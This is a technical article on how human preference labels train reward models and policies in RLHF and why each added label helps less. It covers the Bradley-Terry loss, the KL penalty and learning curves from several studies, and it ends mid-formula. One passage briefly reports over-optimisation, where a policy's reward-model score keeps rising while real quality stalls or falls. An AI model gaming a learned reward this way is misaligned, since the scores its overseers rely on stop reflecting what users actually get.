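# Diminishing returns from human preference labels in training AI models

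## What a preference label is and how it trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Its basic unit of data is the preference label, one person's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The person who gives it is called a labeller. Developers use RLHF when no rule or answer key can define a good response, for instance when a user wants a poem, or reassurance the night before a presentation. Researchers used the method in 2017 to train agents to play Atari games, and later to train language models to summarise texts and follow instructions. OpenAI named it as the training method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022 (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

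The first few thousand labels can change a model a great deal, and each further thousand usually changes it less. A common explanation is that once both responses are good, labellers can't see enough difference between them to pick the better one consistently. Whether that explanation holds depends on what a single label does in training.

### From a choice to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date. He and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach tomorrow, and he is nervous and excited. One summary of the post, Summary A, comes from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. In it, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring. The man wrote the other,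 Summary B, himself. It describes a "first date after 3 years in a relationship" and calls him terrified.

A labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks the one that better conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. Suppose the labeller picks A because B could leave a reader thinking the man is newly single.

The label consists only of that choice. It records that A is better than B, but not whether A is good, and usually not how much better it is. Some interfaces ask for a graded answer (early work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an eight-point scale), but Lambert notes that developers reduce the grades to a winner and a loser before training. The standard calculation therefore treats "far better" and "slightly better" as the same label.

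The label next goes to the reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, a score, for a prompt and a response together. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

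Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own. Adding 10 to every score would leave every probability unchanged.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices labellers actually made become as probable as possible. In practice this means making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all labelled pairs:

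loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Probability of preferring A | Loss if the labeller picks A | Loss if the labeller picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Suppose the untrained reward model scores beach summary A at 0.1 and B at 0.3. The gap is −0.2, so the model assigns a 45% probability to the labeller's actual choice, A, and the loss is 0.80. The update raises A's score and lowers B's. The size of the push on the gap, found by differentiating the loss, is one minus the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice, here 0.55. If the model had already scored A higher than B by 3, the push would have been 0.05. A label that the reward model already predicts with high probability hardly changes it, which is one reason to expect later labels to do less than early ones.

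If a pair is close, with a true probability of 55%, and the reward model has the gap exactly right at 0.2, each label still pushes the gap by about half a unit. But 55% of labels push it up by 0.45 and 45% push it down by 0.55, so on average they cancel. A 55% pair differs from a 50% pair only by a small surplus of labels in one direction, and a single label gives almost no information about that surplus. The pair's margin is the distance of its probability from one half, which is 45 percentage points in the top row of the table and 5 in the bottom row.

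The formula is an approximation. A reward model that gives each response one score cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) aims to fix this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the procedure also assumes that each person has a preference between the two responses and that the task captures it. They think this is plausible when one response is clearly better, but much less so for ambiguous or value-laden comparisons.

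### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model that the whole exercise is meant to improve. It starts as a copy of the model that learned by imitation. It receives a prompt, writes a response, and gets a score from the reward model; a reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the bare score. For a prompt x and a response y, their reward was

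R = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the policy writes this response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To take invented numbers: if a summary scores 2, the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to write it, and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3 and the reward 1.7. The penalty keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model had training, and it discourages the policy from giving one kind of answer to everything.

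No labeller takes part in this stage. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 whose recipe became the standard one, Lambert gives about 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. A label can only affect the policy by way of the reward model's scores. (Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant from 2023, skips the separate reward model and updates the policy on the labelled pairs themselves.)

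After training, the larger policy of Stiennon and colleagues summarised the beach post again. Unlike summary A, the new summary mentions that this is a first ever date, that the man will cycle there, and that he is nervous and excited. Many labels together produced this change, from a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

### Where human labels stand in 2026

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, human labels were the only practical way to train a reward model. As of September 2026, the date of the current edition of Lambert's textbook, they are one of several options. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly let a program check the answer and use the result as the reward. For open-ended responses, another language model can replace the labeller, sometimes using a written list of criteria. Lambert puts the price of a human label at about a dollar or more, occasionally above ten dollars, and the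 price of an AI judgement at less than a cent.

Human labels remain in use despite that price difference. Lambert writes that academic studies find AI-generated preference labels work about as well, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. The companies do not publish how much of each they use, so this part of his account relies on what people in the industry believe, not on verifiable figures.

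### Three yardsticks

Whether more labels still help depends on what one measures, and researchers use at least three different things.

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs kept back from training) on which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score. It takes little compute to measure, but it ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 3. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped winner and loser in 30% of the labels of four public datasets. In 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model, the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy. But its predicted probabilities drifted towards one half, and the scores the policy trains on lost much of their spread.

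Win rate measures how often judges prefer the trained policy's responses to those of a fixed comparison, which is closer to what developers want. In the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, which used human-written summaries as the comparison, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, and a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation won 43%. But win rate can't exceed 100%, so it flattens as the comparison becomes too weak, even if the policy keeps improving steadily. For example, if a policy's score lead over the comparison rises in equal steps from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Bradley-Terry formula gives win rates of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%.

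The third measure, agreement, is how often two labellers choose the same response from a pair. It depends on the labellers and the pairs, so more training data won't raise it. If each labeller prefers A with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This gives 91%, 61% and 50.5% for the three rows of the table. Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs; in the summarisation project, labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time.

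One of these measures can stop improving while another continues to improve. On pairs with a true probability of 55%, even a reward model with perfect scores would match a single held-out label only 55% of the time, so its accuracy can level off while the policy trained on it keeps winning more often. Accuracy on fresh pairs can even fall as a policy improves, if both responses get better and the choice between them gets harder. Shen and colleagues found that larger training sets raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but often did not raise it on RewardBench, a general test collection for reward models, and sometimes lowered it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The reward model's own score for the policy is an even worse guide, because it can keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

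### Three claims

People who say that preference labels "stop working" after a while tend to run three claims together:

- Early labels bring large gains.
- Later labels bring smaller gains.
- The gains shrink, and finally stop, because the distinctions that remain are too fine for people to label reliably.

The first two claims describe the shape of a curve, and anyone can check them by training on 1,000 labels, then 2,000, then 4,000. The curve alone cannot show that fine distinctions cause the flattening, because learning curves flatten in most of machine learning, even on tasks where every label is correct. Mistakes that labellers share, or weaknesses in the training method, could also flatten this one. If fine distinctions are the cause, progress should slow where agreement between labellers approaches 50%, and the slowdown should come later with labellers who can tell the responses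 apart more consistently.

"Too fine to label reliably" can also mean either that a person has a weak preference or that they have none. Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a leading AI model of early 2025, and asks which is better. Somebody who would pick the first in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible, because enough labels will reveal the lean toward the first poem. Somebody with no preference will still click on one of the poems because the task requires an answer, and collecting more of these clicks adds no information.

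Diminishing returns are different from a plateau. Under diminishing returns, each added label improves the model less than the one before, but the model keeps improving. Suppose accuracy rises by one percentage point with every doubling of the data. Going from 10,000 labels to 20,000 adds one point, the next point takes another 20,000 labels, and the one after that takes 40,000. A team might sensibly stop buying labels at some stage, even though more would still help. On a plateau, added labels bring no measurable improvement, however many there are.

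Whether a gain is measurable depends partly on the size of the test set. At an accuracy of 70%, a test on 1,000 held-out pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so noise can easily hide a one-point gain from doubling the number of labels. Some reported plateaus may just be slow improvement measured on test sets too small to detect it.

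## Why the first few thousand labels change so much

Early labels bring large gains even though each one, a choice between two responses, carries at most one bit of information. Five thousand labels carry at most 625 bytes, enough to store about a hundred words of English. That is too little to teach a person to write, but plenty to tell a competent writer what kind of text you want. The early experiments suggest that the first labels do roughly the latter.

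### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the method using simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Each policy began with random settings. A labeller watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, or called a tie. A reward model learned from these choices, and the policy was trained to raise its scores from that model while labellers compared new clips. Most labellers were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and needed three to five seconds per pair.

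On eight robot tasks, 700 labels brought the policies close to the level that ordinary reinforcement learning reached with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 labels, the policies improved substantially on most of them, but the Qbert policy never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The best-known result is a backflip, which had no ready-made reward formula. The researchers themselves compared 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, and a simulated robot called Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

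These policies had no pretraining to explain the gains, so their skill came from practice. They tried actions and received scores from the reward model, while labellers gave feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. The labels only had to convey the goal. On the robot tasks the goal was simple, because the true rewards were short formulas of distances, positions and velocities. The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score.

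Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing in one Atari run.

### Five thousand choices about style

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, in a version with 774 million parameters. The model read a short excerpt from a book and continued it for about a sentence. Labellers saw four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one or, in a second task, the most "vividly descriptive" one. (A choice among four carries up to two bits.)

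In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. In the untuned model's continuation, one of them introduces herself and her friend Mike. After the model is trained on 5,000 choices, a typical continuation begins, "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased".

Judges preferred the tuned model's continuation to the untuned model's for 88% of excerpts on the happy task and 86% on the descriptive one. Quadrupling the data made little difference. The model trained on 5,000 labels won 48% and 47% of direct comparisons with one trained on 20,000. Each comparison used 1,024 excerpts, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a small advantage for the larger dataset is quite possible. Performance got worse only below 5,000 labels. The team had no estimate of how much results vary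 between training runs and attributed one poor result at 2,500 labels to this variation, so the experiment doesn't show very precisely where the gains from more labels level off.

These gains came from unreliable labels. On the happy task, the researchers chose the same continuation as the hired labellers only 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Low agreement therefore can't be enough to stop progress. (The same project's summarisation models, with up to 60,000 labels, learned mainly to copy sentences, which is a different kind of problem.)

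### What the model can already do

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, does for the model what practice did for the robots. GPT-2 had trained on plenty of cheerful prose before any labeller saw its output.

A base model, which has had only pretraining, often makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question by repeating it or inventing several more. But it can behave much better without any change to its parameters. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's text. This was enough to make the model act as an assistant, and it often avoided harmful behaviour even though none of the conversations showed a refusal. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues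 (2023) needed only three examples and a general instruction for strong base models to match some tuned versions, including Llama-2-70b-chat, which was trained with RLHF.

The mathematics of the training step also describes a selection. With the penalised reward from the previous section, the best possible policy has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Training multiplies the probability the starting model gave each response by a factor that grows with the response's score. As an invented example, suppose the starting model answers politely 5% of the time and rudely 95% of the time, polite answers score 1 point higher, and β is 0.2. The odds of a polite answer rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and its probability goes from 5% to 89%. A modest difference in score has made a rare behaviour the usual one. But if the starting model produces some behaviour once in a billion responses,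 the same factor leaves it rarer than one in a million. In practice, the policy would never produce that behaviour during training, so it would never get a score for it.

### One label, many responses

A label on one pair of responses also changes the reward model's scores for responses that no labeller has seen. If a labeller rejects a summary because it drifts off topic, training on that label lowers the scores of other off-topic summaries too. This happens because the reward model is a language model, and it represents off-topic summaries in similar ways even when the posts they summarize have nothing in common.

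A rough calculation shows how quickly this can work. Suppose exactly one of the two responses has some feature in a share f of all pairs, and in those pairs labellers prefer the response with the feature with margin m. After n labels, about nf of them bear on the feature, and the observed preference has a standard error of about 0.5/√(nf). For the margin to reach two standard errors, the number of labels must be about

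n = 1 / (f · m²).

| Invented feature | Pairs that differ in it | Labellers prefer it | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on topic | 50% | 80% of the time | 22 |
| Has a slightly warmer tone | 50% | 55% of the time | 800 |
| Gets a date right | 2% | 80% of the time | 560 |
| Orders an argument slightly better | 2% | 55% of the time | 20,000 |

Real features overlap, so the true number of labels needed will be larger, but the ranking should hold. Common and obvious differences need very few labels. Learning to get dates right takes 25 times as many labels as learning to stay on topic, although labellers find both equally easy to judge. Learning can therefore slow down simply because the remaining differences come up less often.

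Evidence is mixed on whether choosing pairs of very different responses improves training, as it should if obvious differences drive the early gains. Shen and colleagues compared pairs whose responses were unlike each other in wording and content with random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference at a billion or more. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead kept the 10% of pairs that were hardest for a model to separate. Training on these pairs beat five other selection methods.

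Neither experiment measured how obvious the pairs were to people. But both results are consistent with the loss function, under which a pair that the reward model already predicts correctly hardly changes the model. A capable language model probably needs only a few examples of an obvious distinction, and paying for more is a waste of money.

### The start-up cost

With very few labels, a reward model may learn almost nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size showed "very little improvement over near-chance loss", and the policies optimised against them also gained little. Above that number, every size improved with more data, and the larger reward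 models generally improved faster.

The finding concerns loss rather than accuracy. A reward model that gives every pair a 50% probability has a loss of 0.693. One that picks the right response 60% of the time, and gives each pick a 60% probability, has a loss of 0.673. So a model's loss can be near chance even when its accuracy is noticeably above 50%.

Coincidence is a likely explanation for the threshold. A language model has thousands of internal features that might account for the labels. If 1,000 irrelevant features each differ in every pair, then after 100 labels about 50 of them will seem to matter, because by chance they lean at least 60 to 40 towards either the chosen or the rejected responses. A second pass over the same labels will show the same false patterns. By 2,000 labels, chance leans of this kind have shrunk to about 52 to 48, and the real preferences stand out. Noisy labels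 can't explain the threshold, because the simulated labeller always chose the response it scored higher. Too little training can't explain it either, because going through the same comparisons four times instead of once changed nothing, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

The 2,000-label threshold does not apply to every task. Gao and colleagues used a broad range of instructions, whereas each of the robots trained with 700 labels had a single task with a simple goal. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models don't cross the threshold much earlier, but they warn that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their setup.

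Askell and colleagues found that a reward model can do part of its early learning without labellers. They first trained the model on millions of pairs from public Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that removed vandalism. They then trained it on either 500 or 5,000 human-labelled pairs from each of seven target datasets, which included the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. At 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but had no effect on smaller ones. At 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

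The team compared two versions of the extra stage. In one, the reward model learned to predict which of two forum posts ranked higher. In the other, it saw one post at a time, once tagged as good and once as bad, and learned to score the correct tag higher. The tagged version led to about 5% better accuracy after 500 target pairs and 2% better after 5,000. The team thinks this is because a reward model trained on rankings has to unlearn the forum's particular order before it can learn a new one. The comparison suggests that the extra stage teaches a general readiness to tell good text from bad, which the model would otherwise have to learn from some of the first human labels.

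Very small preference sets can still fail today. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes preference tuning for writing sonnets, scored by overlap with a reference text. From a base of nearly 42, a set of 97 pairs raised the score by 0.19 points and a set of 65 pairs raised it by 0.28. A set of 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts did not improve it. The model was small and overlap is a crude measure of a poem's quality, but the last result again suggests that variety matters more than repetition.

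So the full curve is probably S-shaped, starting flat, then climbing steeply, then slowly leveling off. The flat start is easy to overlook because it takes up so little of the chart. Gao and colleagues trained on up to 90,000 comparisons, and on a linear chart of that range, the first 2,000 take up about 2% of the width.

### Seven thousand labels on a larger model

More recent measurements come from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba. The team turned Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, into a reward model using datasets of different sizes. The smallest, HelpSteer2, has about 7,000 comparisons from trained labellers, and the largest, RLHFlow, has about 800,000. The team also reused Askell and colleagues' idea, with 15 million pairs based on Stack Exchange votes. The table gives accuracy on pairs from several test collections, where guessing scores 50%.

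| Test | 7,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs | Forum votes, then 7,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat (RewardBench) | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Reasoning (RewardBench) | 96.7% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Choices by users of a chatbot comparison site | 64.8% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Well-written but wrong or off-topic responses | 83.1% | 87.9% | 89.8% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8% | 72.2% | 69.3% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8% | 87.8% | 77.7% |

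Using more than a hundred times as many labels added half a percentage point on ordinary chat and 15 points on the harder mathematics test. Wang and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses from a Qwen model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, the chosen responses scored 88.5 with the small dataset and 90.4 with the large one.

The datasets in these columns differ in content as well as size, so the columns don't form a single learning curve. The table also has no column for zero labels, so it shows how close a small dataset comes to a large one, but not how much a small dataset improves on having none. The number of labels needed also depends on how developers collect them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched the results of 200,000 conventionally collected labels with fewer than 20,000, though a model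 simulated the labeller.

### Style or substance?

If early labels mostly select among behaviours the model already has, they might change little besides its manner. *LIMA* (2023) calls this idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. However, the paper's evidence came from 1,000 written demonstrations, not from preference labels.

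Lin and colleagues tested the idea word by word. They took responses from a tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and checked what the base model would have predicted at each position. The tuned model's token (a word or part of a word) was the base model's top prediction in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the facts in the answers usually matched. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used a related experiment, in which a large base model wrote most of each response and a small tuned model supplied single words where the large model's prediction was uncertain. These few words were enough to move the large model towards the narrow range of outputs typical of tuned models.

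These percentages understate the effect of tuning. At every position, the base model was given the tuned model's text up to that point. It may continue "Thank you for asking! The" with a good answer, but it might never have begun that way on its own. A single word can also determine the rest of a response, as when a reply to a dangerous request starts with "sorry". And since most tuned models learn from demonstrations before preference labels, the test can't separate the effects of the two stages.

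Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that reward models pick up style first. They split their Stack Exchange test pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the reward model's accuracy was 82% where the longer answer had won and only 57% where the shorter one had. Its choices also correlated more strongly with length than the forum users' votes did. Longer responses win more often in preference datasets generally, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, so length is an easy pattern to learn first. However, some current reward models overcorrect and penalise wordy answers, while an older one favours them, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

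Style and substance are also hard to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of tuning that only restyles a response. When this part was added to a base model that had answered immediately, the model worked through the problem in numbered steps and was right more consistently. Opening with "To find" is a matter of style, but it leads the model to restate the question and then solve it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) questions whether tuning's effects on reasoning are mostly superficial, as earlier studies of style suggested, and cites systematic gains from more post-training data.

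The early gain therefore seems to come mostly from a change in which existing behaviours the model uses. Users may see this as style, but it can also make answers more accurate or safer. Distinctions that depend on content take more labels to learn. In the Stack Exchange experiment, accuracy on pairs where the longer answer had won stayed roughly level from the start, while accuracy on the other pairs rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled.

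## How gains shrink as labels are added

When accuracy rises by the same amount each time the data doubles, the learning curve is logarithmic. As a formula, a reward model's accuracy after n labels is

accuracy(n) = a + b · log₂(n),

where b is the gain per doubling and a sets the height of the curve. The slope at n labels is about 1.44 · b/n, so the 10,000th label adds a tenth as much as the 1,000th. The curve never becomes flat, but the price of the next point of accuracy doubles whenever the dataset does.

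### The price of a point

Stiennon and colleagues measured how reward model accuracy changed with the number of summarisation labels. They trained seven models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points.

| Labels before | Labels after | Labels added | Gain in accuracy | Labels per point |
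|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 1.1 points | 7,300 |
| 16,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 1.1 points | 14,500 |
| 32,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 1.1 points | 29,100 |
| 64,000 | 1,024,000 | 960,000 | 4.4 points (extrapolated) | 218,000 |

The last row assumes that the trend holds for four more doublings, far outside the range that Stiennon and colleagues tested. At a dollar per label, going from 8,000 labels to 16,000 costs $8,000, and going from 32,000 to 64,000 costs $32,000 for the same gain. The extrapolated 4.4 points would cost $960,000.

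Three doublings are too few to show whether the trend will hold. Suppose each doubling brings 15% less than the one before, with gains of 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9 points. The total over the measured range is still 3.3 points, but the next four doublings add 2.5 points instead of the 4.4 expected from the logarithmic curve. All doublings beyond the measured range together can't add more than about 5.3. To tell the two curves apart, researchers would have to detect differences of 0.2 points, which takes a test set of tens of thousands of pairs.

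One reason to doubt the extrapolation is that the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the data, was already approaching the accuracy of a single human. However, a reward model can exceed that accuracy. If 80% of labellers prefer one response, two labellers agree on the pair 68% of the time, but a reward model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a new label 80% of the time.

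Doubling the size of the reward model also raised accuracy, by about 1.8 points, and required no new labels.

The earlier calculation of labels needed per feature suggests one reason a curve might have this shape. Suppose labellers have equally clear preferences about every feature, and there are twice as many features at each halving of frequency. A feature that is half as common takes twice as many labels to learn. Each doubling of the data then makes a new group of features learnable, and together they matter in as many pairs as the previous group did. Accuracy therefore rises by about the same amount with each doubling, even though no labeller in this example finds any comparison difficult. If there are fewer rare features than this, the curve flattens faster.

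### Longer curves

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly found that the accuracy of reward models for Anthropic's early chat assistant rose approximately with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and their seven reward models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model went through the data once, so its accuracy partway through training shows roughly how accurate it would have been with a smaller dataset.

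The straight line fitted the data only loosely. It fitted better for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the mixture, and the pattern was more complicated on the summarisation labels from Stiennon and colleagues. This casts some doubt on the figure of 1.1 points per doubling, which comes from the same summarisation project. The two teams trained their reward models differently, so the straight line may depend partly on the training set-up. Bai and colleagues also left out every pair for which the labeller had given the weakest grade of preference, so their curve doesn't cover the closest comparisons.

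Bai and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy on test pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. From this they expected diminishing returns from further RLHF once a policy scores well. They give three possible causes for the drop in accuracy. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, which would fit the idea that fine distinctions are the obstacle. The training data also contained few very good responses to learn from. Finally, two responses that both score above a high threshold usually have similar scores, which makes pairs selected this way harder for the reward model.

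Better data can fix the shortage of good responses. The team retrained the policy roughly weekly for about five weeks and had labellers compare responses from the latest versions. This added only 22,000 comparisons, but labellers clearly preferred the resulting models. The team also ran a test with the dataset size held fixed, to check that the extra labels alone did not explain the improvement.

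Meta collected far more labels for its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 1.42 million comparisons by Meta's own labellers and 1.5 million from public datasets, about a million of them from Stack Exchange. Meta's labels arrived in weekly batches, and the researchers trained reward models of several sizes as the collection grew. Accuracy was still rising at the end, and they concluded that more labels would improve it further. Shen and colleagues cite this as continued improvement at 2.9 million examples, but that total includes the public data. The accuracy curve follows Meta's weekly batches, so it covers a smaller range.

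The responses changed from week to week along with the amount of data, because Meta kept updating the chat model that wrote them. Its researchers warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it hasn't trained on responses from the newest version. They held out 1,000 test pairs from every batch, so a reward model trained on only the early weeks was also tested on later responses unlike any it had seen. Some of the rise in accuracy probably came from training on these newer responses, and the same number of extra labels on old responses might have raised it less.

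Even with all this data, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched only 63.2% of the labels on the company's own helpfulness test. Accuracy was 80.7% where the labeller had rated the chosen response "significantly better", and 54.7% where the rating was "negligibly better" or unsure. The same model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so a low score can result from a hard test as well as a weak reward model. The researchers argue that accuracy on pairs with a clear preference matters most for improving the chat model. In training, they also required a wider score gap for stronger preferences, which helped mainly on pairs that were easy to separate.

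### Four datasets with different slopes

When data is collected in weekly batches, its amount and content change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Shen and colleagues avoided this by training reward models on increasingly large portions of four completed public datasets, which held between 30,000 and 200,000 examples. The datasets were HH-RLHF, which came from Anthropic's project; SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety; LMSYS, which contains choices made by users of a chatbot comparison site; and UltraFeedback, in which AI models supplied both the responses and the preferences. The reward models had 350 million, 1 billion or 7 billion parameters.

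SafeRLHF had the steepest curve, with average gains of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of the data, depending on the model. Models needed at least half of the SafeRLHF data to reach 95% of their final accuracy, compared with 10% to 25% of the HH-RLHF data.

Reporting accuracy as a share of its final value makes the curve look flatter than it is, because guessing alone gives 50%. Suppose a reward model ends at 70% accuracy and reaches 95% of that, or 66.5%, with a tenth of the data. The remaining 3.5 points then take 3.3 doublings of the data, or about 1.1 points per doubling. Accuracy can therefore seem to have almost levelled off at a tenth of the dataset while still following a curve as steep as the one for summaries.

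On all four datasets, the larger models gained less than the smaller ones from each doubling of the labels. Gao and colleagues had found roughly the opposite, possibly because their simulated labeller never contradicted itself, which left more for a large model to learn. Human labellers do contradict themselves, so a capable model may learn most of their predictable preferences early and gain less from later labels.

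On RewardBench, where more data often failed to help, the choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A team trying to improve safety could therefore buy fourteen times as many labels and get a worse reward model if those labels were about something else.

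Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset report how much better training on the full set works than training on 10% to 25% of it. Buyers would then have some idea of how much they would gain from more labels of the same kind before paying for them.

### Fifteen million forum votes

No company has published a learning curve for 15 million human preference labels, which would cost at least $15 million at the same price per label. Wang and colleagues used forum votes instead. For each Stack Exchange question, they drew two replies with different vote totals and treated the higher-scoring one as the winner. They counted the asker's acceptance of a reply as one more vote. These pairs aren't strictly preference labels, because the totals combine many people's votes and few voters will have compared the two replies directly.

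The team tested 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and chose Stack Exchange because its pairs produced the best reward models on all five test collections. The subject of the questions hardly mattered. A reward model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics forum predicted chatbot users' choices 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for one trained on the whole site.

Reward models trained on pairs of replies that differed by one or two votes did about as well as those trained on pairs that differed by eleven or more. Training on the close pairs gave a lower score on the RewardBench test collection (79.9% against 85.2%) but a higher one on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%). A vote gap depends on how many people saw the question as well as on the quality of the replies, so this is only weak evidence that pairs of similar quality make useful training data.

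For the main experiment, the team trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs, using each pair once. They tracked the loss on twelve test sets. Three were adversarial, with polished responses that contain errors or miss the point. Six were objective, with checkable answers in coding, mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction following. The other three were subjective, and used respectively choices by chatbot users, judgements by trained labellers under detailed guidelines (HelpSteer2), and judgements by GPT-4.

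| Test loss as forum pairs increase | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Objective | No improvement | Falls slightly on some tests, rises on harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Subjective | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

Where the loss fell, it followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of pairs cut it by about the same percentage. If that percentage were 6%, a loss of 0.50 would fall to 0.47 after one doubling and 0.44 after two. Returns diminished here too, but the loss kept falling across millions of pairs.

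Results on objective tests complicate the finding that larger models gain less per doubling. On a set of very hard science questions, the same forum pairs improved the largest model's performance but worsened the 7-billion-parameter model's. A team that tested only the smaller models would have concluded that more data was useless or harmful.

After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss suddenly dropped while its gradients (the size of its updates) spiked. Wang and colleagues call this "a moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. They saw this in only one run, so an accident of the optimisation in that run is hard to rule out. But if they are right, extrapolating a smooth curve can underestimate later gains as well as overestimate them.

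### Does style explain the flat curves?

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on subjective tests partly to style. As training went on, their reward models relied less on length and formatting, but chatbot users and GPT-4 often favour long, heavily formatted answers. When a reward model stops rewarding length, its scores will match these judges' preferences less often, even if it gets better at scoring content.

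To test this, they gave the reward model some help with style. They replaced its score gap D with

R = α · D + β · Z,

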